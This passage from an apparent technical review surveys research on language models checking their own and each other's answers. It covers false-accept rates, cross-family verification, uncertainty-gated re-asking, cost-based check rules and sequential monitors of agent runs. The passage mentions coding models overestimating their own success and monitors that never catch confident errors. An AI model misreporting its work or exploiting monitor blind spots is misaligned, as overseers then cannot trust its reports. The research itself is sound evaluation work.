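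Since the verifiers didn't know who had written an answer, they can't have been reacting to a name. They may have found their own style more convincing, or they may have repeated the mistake they made when answering. There is good evidence that models repeat their mistakes even in a fresh context, where the first answer can't influence them. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer 1,503 questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, only 8% of the new answers were correct, while 76% repeated the original error or were compatible with it.

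### Asking a narrower question

Showing verifiers where to look in an image made them stricter but not clearly better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. When Jin and colleagues marked the relevant region for 194 model-question pairs, acceptance fell by about 8 points for wrong answers and 6 for correct ones.

Supplying a decisive fact helped more. In another test, five small verifier models judged whether a marked box lay in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half. They gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts with no extra information, 57% when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when it included the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. Even when given the deciding coordinate, the models often failed to use it.

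Jin and colleagues turned this into a method called MirageCheck, which rechecks accepted answers by having one model do three separate jobs:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer. A text-only call then turns the disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question, such as "On which side of the chest is the shadow?"
2. A fresh call sees the image and the neutral question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
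3. Another call sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which came first. The acceptance stands only if this call picks the original answer.

MirageCheck lowered the average false-accept rate from 73% to 40% and raised balanced accuracy from 55.5% to 61.2%. Those figures imply that it also lowered the true-accept rate, from about 84% to 62%. An acceptance now multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 1.6. If a model is right 40% of the time, about 51% of the answers it accepts are correct, up from 43%.

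MirageCheck takes about nine calls per answer, but the extra calls alone don't explain the gain. On two of the datasets, Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary self-checks. MirageCheck's verdicts were right 54% of the time, compared with 45% for the vote, but this comparison covers fewer than half of the planned cases because the methods often failed to return a verdict.

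It is unclear how far these results apply beyond medical images. In a separate comparison of five models, false-accept rates were 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones, so the 71% figure is probably too high for most other tasks. Jin and colleagues measured the own-error odds ratios only on medical images. Many questions about these images depend on one fine visual detail, so checking an answer takes the same skill as producing it. A refund agent with access to the payment log can check its answers more easily by comparing them with the log.

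### Self, same-family and cross-family checking

For text tasks, the broadest comparison is by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They measure verifier gain, which is accepted precision minus the proposer's own accuracy. In the first section's example, a verifier with a false-accept rate of 0.4 raised precision from 70% to 84%, a gain of 14 points. The formula for accepted precision gives

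gain = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

where p is the proposer's accuracy. This estimates the benefit of asking the proposer again and again until the verifier accepts an answer. To test the estimate, Lu and colleagues ran that procedure with 144 pairs of models. The real gains followed the predicted ones, and did so more closely with ten attempts than with three.

The full study covers 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine problem sets, including Sudoku, logic formulas, matrix multiplication, school maths and science questions. The main comparison uses 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 series. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked other models in their own family, and largest when they checked models from other families. More capable models accepted more wrong answers from themselves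 and their own family, but slightly fewer wrong answers from other families.

One likely reason is that newer models already check their work while they solve a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1 to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A separate self-check helped the older models somewhat but gave Qwen3 and DeepSeek almost no gain. A reasoning model can fix the errors it notices before it answers, so most of the errors left for a second check are ones it can't notice.

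Lu and colleagues also compared base models from both Qwen generations with versions that had further training in reasoning. The trained models solved more problems but accepted more of their own wrong answers, so they gained less from self-verification. However, they became more useful for checking answers from other model families.

Lu and colleagues also measured the similarity between two models' solutions by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. Greater similarity also went with smaller gains across model families. Within families, the gains were too small to show a clear pattern.

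Verifiers from another family do better in these results, but the comparison doesn't hold the proposer's ability constant. When a strong model checks itself, the proposer is also strong, while the cross-family average includes many weak proposers, which leave more room for improvement. For example, if a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, accuracy among accepted answers is 19 points higher than the proposer's when the proposer is right half the time, but only 5 points higher when it is right 90% of the time. Part of the advantage of cross-family checking could therefore come from weaker proposers.

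The comparison also counts some related models as separate families. The four DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger R1 model, and Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are treated as separate families although Alibaba developed both. If related models share errors, this labeling would make cross-family checking look worse than it is.

### Better proposers make less visible errors

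In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to 4,444 problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning about texts. Verifiers caught a smaller share of errors when the model proposing the answers was more capable. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

This is an extreme pair, and it doesn't separate ability from model family, since the verifier and the stronger proposer both come from Alibaba. But nearly all of the 15 verifiers showed the same trend in all three subjects. The comparison used only problems on which every proposer had given at least one wrong answer, so harder problems alone don't explain why the strong models' errors were harder to catch.

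The difference greatly affects how much an acceptance should raise confidence in an answer. If Qwen2.5-72B accepts 95% of correct answers from both proposers, its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 3.0 for the weak proposer and by 1.14 for the strong one.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the trend to the kinds of errors that models make. Weak models often contradict themselves or make other mistakes visible on the surface. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound. A separate model searched the solutions for surface errors and found fewer as proposers became more capable.

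A verifier can bring a weaker proposer's accuracy close to that of a stronger one. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points.

Zhou and colleagues found a different pattern for correct answers, which verifiers recognised less often as the problems got harder, regardless of which model had solved them. A verifier often works out its own answer and compares it with the proposal, so if its own answer is wrong, it may reject a correct one. On hard problems, 39% of wrongful rejections contained such a mistake. A more capable verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% even for the best verifiers.

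This suggests another explanation for the results by Lu and colleagues. A strong model's errors are hard for any verifier to spot, so its high false-accept rate when checking itself doesn't prove that it favours its own work. Jin and colleagues use a regression to separate the two effects, and the own-error effect remains, though only for small models and medical images.

### Frontier models on olympiad proofs

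The studies above mostly used open models. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested three of that year's leading commercial models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on harder material. The models wrote proofs for 80 recent olympiad problems, and the final set has 200 proofs with 1,860 steps. Human experts, most with graduate degrees in maths or a related field, spent more than 500 hours marking every step. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification.

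The same three models then judged the steps. In the table, a verifier accepts a proof only if it accepts every step. The published rates imply that 42 of the 200 proofs were fully correct, so accepting every proof without checking would give a precision of 21%.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs accepted | Accepted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
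| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 36 of 42 | 10 of 158 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 34 of 42 | 15 of 158 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 41 of 42 | 65 of 158 | 39% |

GPT-5 did far better at verifying proofs than the small models did on medical images, partly because a verifier can reject a flawed proof by objecting to any step, even a correct one. When asked to name the first wrong step, GPT-5 rated only 63% of the flawed proofs correctly. Weaker verifiers accepted almost everything. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, accepted 98% of the correct steps and 90% of the wrong ones.

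These totals combine all three authors. The breakdown by author shows why a self-check alone can mislead. Gemini caught a smaller share of its own errors than of either other model's, which Pandit and colleagues link to earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's errors, so they may have been hard to spot. Claude's errors were the easiest to catch for all three verifiers, including Claude. In this small comparison, the author's ability and the verifier's leniency explain most of the pattern, although whether an error is the verifier's own could still have a modest effect.

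There is some sign that models favor their own correct work. GPT-5 and Gemini were both more likely to accept correct steps they had written themselves. Gemini accepted 93% of its own correct steps and 85% of GPT-5's.

Pandit and colleagues also compared how often each model wrote a correct step with how often it judged its own steps correctly. The second figure was usually higher, which they take as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving. But the second figure can be higher even when a model misses most of its mistakes. A model that accepts every step judges only the correct ones correctly, so its two figures are equal. To raise the second above the first, it only has to reject more incorrect steps than correct ones.

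Giving the verifier more time to reason helped more than asking it several times. Pandit and colleagues scored verifiers by the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps they accepted and the share of wrong steps they rejected. Raising the reasoning effort of the open model gpt-oss-20B from low to high increased its score from 60 to 71. A majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort checks did not meaningfully improve the score.

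### Where self-checking helps

Self-checking is most likely to help when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Filling in a Sudoku grid may take many attempts, but checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated numbers. Lu and colleagues found the largest gains on Sudoku, logic formulas and the two sets of maths problems, and smaller gains on factual questions and matrix multiplication. Checking a fact takes the same knowledge as answering the question, and checking a matrix product more or less means doing the multiplication again. Even on the tasks with the largest gains, self-verification helped less than checking by another model.

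When an agent decides on a refund, it can compare two charges in the payment log without repeating its original reasoning. But if it has misunderstood the shop's refund policy, the same model may well misunderstand it in the same way on a second reading.

A self-check can also be useful as a confidence score, even if the model rarely rejects its own answers. Phalod (2026) tested this in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* with five open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, then scored its own answers with the P(True) method from the second section.

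The self-check requires an extra call, which is only worth making if it improves on information the model has already produced. Phalod compared the self-check with a baseline confidence based on the likelihood of the answer. The model averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option and picks the option with the highest average. The averages are then converted into probabilities, and the chosen option's probability is the baseline confidence. The table gives the AUROC of both scores for several of the models. ARC-Challenge contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions.

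| Model | Questions | Likelihood | Self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | TruthfulQA | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

On ARC-Challenge, the self-check was also clearly better than the baseline for Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it helped TinyLlama only slightly and did worse for DeepSeek. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B would matter in practice. As the model went from answering only the questions it was most confident about to answering all of them, its average error rate was 36% with the likelihood score and 14% with the self-check.

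Results on TruthfulQA were much less favourable. TinyLlama's 0.363 is worse than guessing, so its self-check usually gave wrong answers the higher score. An entropy-weighted rule that relied on it could do harm. Describing the task as an audit in the prompt raised Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620, just above the baseline. A model that has learned a popular misconception will probably also score it highly during the check. This may explain part of the contrast with ARC-Challenge, although the two sets of questions differ in other ways.

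There are two reasons to be careful with the best result. First, the baseline of 0.555 is close to guessing, so it was easy to beat. Phalod also tried the total log-probability instead of the average, which takes no more compute and was often the better choice on TruthfulQA. Second, the models picked their answers by average likelihood, a crude method that may favour fluent wording over a correct answer. The self-check may therefore have caught mistakes that the models would have avoided by reasoning first, in which case an agent that already reasons before it acts would gain less.

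### Tasks and models covered

The evidence comes mainly from questions with a single correct answer and from olympiad proofs. The strongest evidence that models favour their own errors is limited to six small models and medical images. The comparison of self, same-family and cross-family checking covers open models of up to 72 billion parameters, the newest from 2025. Only the test on proofs includes the most capable models in these studies, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which are also from 2025.

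None of the five studies has a model check an agent's actions before the agent takes them. The closest evidence is the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 overestimated their own success. But each model reviewed only its own work, so the overestimates could reflect leniency, errors that are hard to see, or a preference for its own code. To distinguish these causes, each model would also have to review the code changes that the other two wrote and reviewed.

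## Deciding when to ask again

A self-check often passes the model's mistakes, and every extra call takes time and costs money. Many systems therefore check or re-query only when the model's uncertainty is high. The simplest rule is to ask again if the entropy of the first answer exceeds a threshold.

### Re-asking uncertain questions

*Reinforcement Inference* (Sun, 2026) tested this rule with DeepSeek-v3.2 on 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with ten options each. The model answers once, and the system reads the probability of each option. If the entropy is above 0.8 or the likeliest option has a probability below 0.6, the system asks the question again and shows the model its first answer. The second answer is final. The system uses no separate verifier and never tells the model whether its first answer was right.

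Average entropy was 0.84 for correct first answers and 1.57 for wrong ones, out of a maximum of 2.30. The system re-asked 7,347 questions. The second pass corrected 2,912 wrong answers and made 107 correct ones wrong.

| Policy | Questions re-asked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never re-ask | 0% | 60.72% |
| Re-ask a random subset (expected) | 61.06% | 75.15% |
| Re-ask uncertain questions | 61.06% | 84.03% |
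| Re-ask every question | 100% | 84.35% |

Sun didn't test re-asking a random subset of questions, but we can calculate the expected result from the last row. Re-asking a random 61% of the questions would on average bring 61% of the full gain. Selecting by uncertainty therefore does about nine points better than random selection with the same number of calls.

Sun also tried 16 combinations of thresholds, with entropy limits from 0.7 to 1.3 and probability limits from 0.3 to 0.6. Accuracy stayed between 83.7% and 84.3%, while the share of questions re-asked ranged from 52.8% to 76.3%. The thresholds thus affected how often questions were re-asked much more than they affected accuracy. However, the share was 76.3% for every combination with a probability limit of 0.6, while the main result reports 61.1% at that limit. The main run probably used a lower probability limit than the paper states.

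The "entropy" that Sun computed may actually be −log p, where p is the probability of the chosen answer. Its average for correct answers, 0.844456, is identical to the average of −log p for the correct option. True entropy would be larger unless all the options with nonzero probability were equally likely. The 16 combinations also produced only three different re-ask rates, exactly as if a single cut-off on the chosen answer's probability had decided every case. If so, the experiment supports a plain confidence threshold and provides little evidence about entropy in particular.

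### A second chance or a better prompt

The second prompt repeats the question and includes a notice that the model's last output had high entropy. It also adds instructions to discard that answer, work the problem out from first principles and "Think step by step". The extra reasoning could explain much of the gain.

To test this, Sun gave the model the second prompt alone, without a first attempt. Accuracy was lower than with the ordinary prompt, although Sun gives no figure. This control doesn't settle the question, because the prompt refers to a previous output that didn't exist. A cleaner control would use a first prompt that asks only for careful step-by-step reasoning.

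The first-pass scores also suggest that something was wrong with the first prompt. DeepSeek-v3.2 answered only 14% of the history questions and 16% of the law questions correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Llama-3-70B, an older and much smaller model, scored 57% and 40% in results that Sun reprints. DeepSeek reached 75% and 66% after re-asking, so it evidently had knowledge that the first prompt failed to draw out.

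Models with better first answers gained far less:

| Model | Questions re-asked | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Reasoner | 21.0% | 76.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 57.5% | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.2% | 81.4% | 82.6% |

On the easier MMLU questions, which have four options, accuracy rose only from 91.13% to 91.18%. A developer whose agent already reasons before it answers can expect this method to add perhaps one to three points, not 23.

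### Sending doubtful predictions to a verifier

LipoAgent, the lipid-screening system from the first section, consults a verifier before asking again, but only for predictions with high entropy. On its confidence scale, a prediction split 70% to 30% between two of the ten levels of delivery efficiency scores 0.73, and one spread evenly over five levels scores 0.30.

The verifier checks only whether the prediction fits the stated reasoning. It can flag a prediction of 9 out of 10 when the reasoning describes a poor lipid, but it can't detect an error when the reasoning is wrong in a way that fits the wrong prediction.

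The main ablation varies how many rounds pass before a person settles a disagreement between the predictor and the verifier. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 72.6% when the person stepped in after one round, 76.8% after three and 74.1% after six. Without a person, it was 70.4%, and all three reported measures were the same as for the fine-tuned model with no gate and no verifier. Either the loop achieves nothing until a person joins it, or Li and colleagues reused the earlier figures. Reuse is more likely, because they describe accuracy as rising over the rounds even before a person steps in. Either way, the ablation can't show how much the gate or the verifier contributes.

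The toxicity results are also hard to reconcile with the gate. The fine-tuned model classified toxicity correctly in 90.3% of cases, and the full system in 100%. But the gate measures uncertainty about delivery efficiency, so it should have let a molecule through unchecked if the efficiency prediction was confident, even if the toxicity prediction was wrong. A perfect score requires that no such molecule occurred, or that the gate let very few predictions through.

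### Errors made with confidence

Every gate of this kind fails to check errors that the model makes with confidence. In Sun's main run, 4,685 questions weren't re-asked, and the model had answered 89.1% of them correctly. The other 510 or so answers were wrong and became final. They made up 11% of all first-pass errors.

The share can be much higher for an overconfident model, such as Gemini 3 Pro on the coding tasks in the second section. A gate based on the model's estimates before each task would almost never have triggered a check, even though the model failed most of the tasks.

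Lowering the threshold until every question is asked again doesn't necessarily help. When Sun re-asked all the questions, accuracy rose by only another 0.32 points, or about 39 questions, and runs that re-asked the same share of questions differed by up to 0.2 points. The second pass corrected 69% of the wrong answers on the uncertain questions, but DeepSeek mostly repeated the wrong answers it had given confidently.

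### When a check is worth its cost

An entropy threshold does not account for how serious a mistake would be. The agent asks again at the same level of uncertainty for a $5 refund as for a $500 refund, although a mistake on the second costs a hundred times as much.

A better rule compares expected losses. Let q be the probability that the proposal is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong proposal, ρ the share of wrong proposals that the check catches and puts right, and c the full cost of checking, including time spent on false alarms. Without a check, the expected loss is qL. With a check, it is q(1 − ρ)L + c. The check is worthwhile only if the second is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

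ρqL > c, or q > c/(ρL)

Suppose the refund agent has a 30% chance of being wrong about a $60 refund, and a wrong refund loses the whole amount. A check catches 60% of wrong refunds and costs $2 in total. It saves 0.6 × 0.3 × $60 = $10.80 on average, so the agent should check. For a $5 refund, the average saving is $0.90, so the agent should pay the refund without checking.

The break-even error probability for the $60 refund is 2/(0.6 × 60), or 5.6%. If a self-check catches only 30% of the errors, the break-even probability doubles to 11%. For the $5 refund and a check that catches 60% of the errors, it is 67%.

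The rule also explains why confident errors are hard to handle. A gate can underestimate q for these errors, and ρ tends to be low on them when the same model is re-queried. The calculation will be wrong unless the developer has measured q and ρ specifically on confident cases.

### Choosing which steps to review

*Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* derives the same rule for SAG, an agent that takes one action at a time and can ask a critic before it acts. The critic is the same model with a different prompt. It suggests an action, which the agent takes instead of its own.

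SAG doesn't estimate the quantities in the rule. It assumes that checking pays when the agent is undecided, and it uses two signals of indecision. One is the entropy over the available actions, divided by its maximum. The other is the margin between the two likeliest actions, log p₁ − log p₂. SAG asks the critic if

normalised entropy + (1 if the margin is below 0.2, otherwise 0) > 0.4

A small margin is therefore enough by itself to make SAG ask again. Suppose the agent has 20 possible actions and assigns a probability of 52% to one, 48% to another and zero to the rest. The normalised entropy is only 0.23 because 18 actions are ruled out, but the remaining two are almost equally likely. The margin is 0.08, which is small enough for SAG to ask again.

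The main tests used ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks such as finding, cleaning and moving objects, with Qwen2.5-7B as both agent and critic. SAG also fine-tunes the agent on its successful runs after every ten successes. The following comparison gives all three agents that training:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 30.2% | 57,000 |
| Critic at every step | 74.2% | 341,000 |
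| SAG | 78.3% | 56,000 |

Training alone clearly doesn't account for SAG's result. The evidence that selective checking beats constant checking is weaker, since their results differ by between five and six tasks out of 134. The paper also reports SAG's success rate without the gate as 62.0% in one table and 74.8% in another. The token savings are much better established. SAG used no more tokens than the agent without a critic, probably because successful runs end sooner.

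Entropy contributed little to this result. Removing only entropy lowered success from 78.3% to 77.6%, a difference of one task, while removing only the margin lowered it to 74.6%, a difference of five tasks. For an agent that must pick one action, the gap between the top two actions may matter more than how the remaining probability is spread.

The gate also worked better after training. Early in the test, the average gate score was 1.15 in successful runs and 1.13 in failed ones, so it didn't separate them. By the end, the averages were 0.45 and 1.30. Over the same period, critic calls fell from 2.85 to 1.10 per task while success rose from 71% to 83%.

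SAG used the same thresholds for all three sets of tasks in the study, regardless of how much harm a mistake would do or how many tokens a critique would use. Raising the main threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 on ALFWorld reduced the tokens per task to 45,000 and the success rate to 66.1%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the value of a completed task, which a developer would have to add to the rule. The paper also lists SAG's failures, which include confident mistakes, wrong advice from the critic, and early errors that no later critique can undo.

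### Accept, reject or consult a trusted source

Unlike the rules so far, a rule with two thresholds can guarantee a particular error rate if the agent has access to a trusted source, often called an oracle. The agent accepts proposals that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and consults the oracle about the rest. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, for example, the refund agent would pay at a score of 0.9, refuse at 0.2 and ask an employee at 0.5.

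*Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) presents OMVV, a method that adjusts the thresholds while the system runs. OMVV also sends a small random share of accepted and rejected proposals to the oracle, which eventually reveals when a verifier is confidently wrong. These checks only adjust the thresholds. The original decision stands, although the refund agent's operator could choose to reverse it.

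Suppose the target is to accept at most 20% of wrong proposals. Whenever the oracle identifies a wrong proposal, OMVV changes the upper threshold τ by

η × (a − 0.2) / s

where a is 1 if the agent had accepted the proposal and 0 if not, η is a small step size, and s is the probability with which the oracle was consulted. With η = 0.01 and spot checks on 10% of acceptances, a wrong acceptance raises τ by 0.01 × 0.8/0.1 = 0.08. A wrong proposal from the middle range, which always goes to the oracle, lowers τ by 0.002. Dividing by s makes each spot-checked error stand for the nine that nobody checked. The upward and downward moves balance when the agent accepts 20% of wrong proposals. The lower threshold works the same way for correct proposals that the agent rejects.

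OMVV keeps separate thresholds for each of several cheap verifiers and uses one verifier per proposal. It gradually shifts towards the verifier with the best combination of cost and agreement with the oracle. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that, on average, OMVV's loss per decision approaches that of the best single verifier.

They also prove a limit on errors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-accept rate over the whole stream of proposals is at most the target plus a margin. For one verifier that has judged N wrong proposals, the margin is

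(1 + 2η/s) / (ηN) + √(2 log(4/δ) / (Ns)) + log(4/δ) / (3Ns)

where s is now the lowest spot-check probability. The same limit applies to wrongly rejected proposals, with N counting correct ones. The proof needs no assumptions about the proposals or the verifiers, which may change at any time. It does require spot checks with a fixed minimum probability and an oracle that is always right.

The margin shrinks slowly. With η = 0.05, spot checks on 10% of decisions and 95% confidence, it is 0.35 after 1,000 wrong proposals, so a target of 20% guarantees only that the rate is below 55%. After 100,000 wrong proposals, the margin is 0.03. The limit applies to the rate over the whole stream, so the agent could exceed it on a difficult type of refund and stay below it on easy ones.

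The guarantee doesn't limit the number of oracle calls, which falls as the verifier improves. If the verifier's scores were pure noise, OMVV could still meet both 20% targets by accepting a fifth of the proposals, rejecting a fifth and sending the remaining 60% to the oracle.

In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each problem and two small Qwen models served as the cheap verifiers. One oracle call costs 1 unit, and the verifiers cost 0.1 and 0.2. The table gives the results on 400 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Both error targets were 20%.

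| Method | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Sent to oracle | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B alone | 76.6% | 8.5% | 27.1% | 0.371 |
| Qwen2.5-3B alone | 58.5% | 8.1% | 14.3% | 0.343 |
| OMVV | 16.5% | 19.2% | 19.5% | 0.308 |

OMVV met both targets on all four sets of problems and had the lowest cost on each. But besides the verifier's score, it also used the number of the other four answers that agreed with the one under review. On MATH, the verifiers gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so the agreement count may explain much of the improvement. A program checked the answers exactly on the logic puzzles and algebra problems, but the oracle for MATH and the factual questions was GPT-4o, so the error rates on those two sets measure disagreement with GPT-4o.

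### Testing a run step by step

Another problem is that false alarms accumulate when a verifier scores every step of an agent's run. If each step of a good run has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the steps are independent, 64% of good 20-step runs will have at least one. A monitor that restarts the agent at the first alarm would therefore discard work from most good runs of that length.

Sequential testing avoids this by accumulating evidence over the whole run. After each step, the monitor computes

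M = P(scores so far, if the run will fail) / P(scores so far, if the run will succeed)

and stops the run if M reaches 1/α. In successful runs, the average value of M stays at 1 however long they last. A result called Ville's inequality then implies that M ever reaches 1/α in at most a share α of them. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor therefore stops at M = 20.

Suppose a low score is three times as common in failing runs as in successful ones, a high score is half as common, and the scores are independent within each kind of run. After two low scores, M = 9 and the agent continues. A third low score raises M to 27, and the monitor stops the agent. If the third score had been high, M would have fallen to 4.5.

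*E-valuator* (2025) applies this kind of test to the scores that any verifier gives to an agent's successive steps. The test is guaranteed to stop at most a chosen share of the runs that would have succeeded, no matter how often the operator checks it. The guarantee covers only these false alarms and does not limit how many failing runs continue to the end. If the verifier gives high scores to a confident mistake, M stays low and the monitor never intervenes.

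The exact guarantee also depends on knowing how likely each sequence of scores is in successful and failing runs. A developer has to estimate these probabilities from past runs with known outcomes, and the false-alarm rate can exceed the target if the estimates are poor or the agent's tasks change. OMVV can adapt to such a change because it keeps querying the oracle. A sequential test with fixed estimates needs no oracle during the run, but it can't detect when those estimates are out of date.

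## What repeated asking does to accuracy

An agent that asks again can request a fresh answer by sending the original question without the rejected answer, or it can request a repair by showing the model the rejected answer, usually with the verifier's objection, and asking for a corrected version. Fresh answers to the same question all have the same chance of being right, but a repaired answer depends on the one before it, so errors can build up from round to round.

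### Fresh answers until one passes

Suppose the refund agent is right nine times out of ten on the easier 75% of complaints and one time in ten on the harder 25%, so it handles 70% correctly overall. The verifier accepts 90% of correct proposals and 40% of wrong ones. On the first pass, 84% of the accepted proposals are correct, as in the first section's table.

The agent then asks again about every complaint whose proposed answer failed the check, and repeats this until each complaint has an accepted answer. The table shows what happens to 1,000 complaints.

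| Round | Newly accepted | Share correct | Accepted so far | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 84% | 750 | 84% |
| 2 | 158 | 66% | 908 | 81% |
| 3 | 48 | 42% | 956 | 79% |
| All later rounds | 44 | 24% | 1,000 | 76% |

Accuracy falls because the share of hard complaints among those remaining rises from 25% in the first round to 55% in the second and 82% in the third. Each attempt at a hard complaint has a 9% chance of producing a correct answer that passes and a 36% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes, so only one in five accepted answers to hard complaints is correct.

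If the agent had a 70% chance of success on every complaint, accepted answers would be 84% correct in every round. The gain formula Lu and colleagues use also gives 84% when applied to the average accuracy, so it overstates the benefit of re-asking if difficulty varies this much.

Re-asking is still more accurate than paying every first proposal unchecked, which would be right 70% of the time. But compared with passing the 250 rejected complaints to an employee after one round, re-asking adds 135 correct automatic decisions and 115 wrong ones. It is worthwhile only if a wrong decision costs less than about 1.2 times what a correct automatic one saves. A developer with labelled examples can choose a limit on the number of rounds by measuring accuracy separately for each round, since the overall figure doesn't show how inaccurate the late acceptances are.

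A sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer. If it also accepts every correct one, the probability of solving a question within n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of success on one attempt. Even a hard question with p = 0.1 has a 79% chance of being solved within 15 attempts.

### Repairs that fix and repairs that break

Let a be the share of answers that are right before a round of repair, d the chance that the round breaks a right answer and r the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Then

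next accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the wrong answers that the round fixes. Accuracy stops changing when the losses, ad, equal the gains, (1 − a)r. Solving for a gives the limit

r / (r + d)

Repeated repair moves an agent's accuracy from 70% towards 64% when d = 0.05 and r = 0.09, but towards 78% when r is raised to 0.18.

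False acceptances alone can make this difference. Suppose the agent repairs only rejected answers, and a repair fixes 30% of the wrong answers and breaks half of the right ones. If the verifier accepts 90% of right answers, d is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Since wrong answers that pass the check never reach the repair step,

r = (1 − false-accept rate) × 0.3

| | False-accept rate 0.4 | False-accept rate 0.7 |
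|---|---|---|
| r | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy after one round | 71.9% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy after five rounds | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| Limit | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Stopping at the first acceptance | 76.4% | 70.0% |

A model that is too lenient with its own errors thus lowers the limit, however good it is at fixing the errors it notices.

In the first four rows, the verifier judges every answer again in each round, so it may reject a right answer that it accepted earlier. In the last row, the agent keeps the first accepted answer. This protects most right answers from later rejection, so even with the lenient verifier, accuracy ends where it started. It also makes false acceptances permanent, which is why accuracy with the stricter verifier ends slightly below its limit.

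The limit doesn't depend on the starting accuracy, so the same loop can help a weak agent and harm a strong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that a small harm rate can cancel a much larger recovery rate when most answers are already right. For example, if an agent starts at 95% with a harm rate of d = 0.05 and a recovery rate of r = 0.18, one round breaks 4.75% of all answers and fixes only 0.9%, so accuracy drops to about 91%.

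Several groups use this model under different names. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) measures the two rates separately and cites Liu and Meng (2026), who use them to model repeated self-revision. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) applies the model to a single problem, whose solution moves back and forth between correct and incorrect.

On a single problem, more than half of the versions will be correct in the long run as long as r exceeds d. With r = 0.09 and d = 0.05, for instance, 64% would be correct. A vote over many versions could then find the right answer even though the latest version is often wrong. But if r is below d on a hard problem, and the wrong versions agree with each other, the vote would pick the wrong answer. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) tracks both outcomes for the most common answer among several refined solutions. The change in accuracy is the share of questions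 on which the vote becomes right minus the share on which it becomes wrong.

### Self-critique, sound checks and plain resampling

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) drew attention to how self-correction can make answers worse. They had models revise their answers to maths, common-sense and factual questions without outside feedback, and compared how often answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Models often failed to detect their own errors and sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

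Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati extended the test to as many as 15 rounds in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it has to give connected points different colours. In Blocksworld, it has to plan how to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

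In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 proposed a solution, judged it in a separate call and tried again if it found a fault. Each new prompt contained all the earlier attempts and critiques. In other versions, a sound program replaced GPT-4 as the verifier and reported either only that the solution was wrong or what its first error was. In plain resampling, GPT-4 received just the original prompt each time, without earlier attempts or feedback, until the program accepted a solution or the attempts ran out.

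| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
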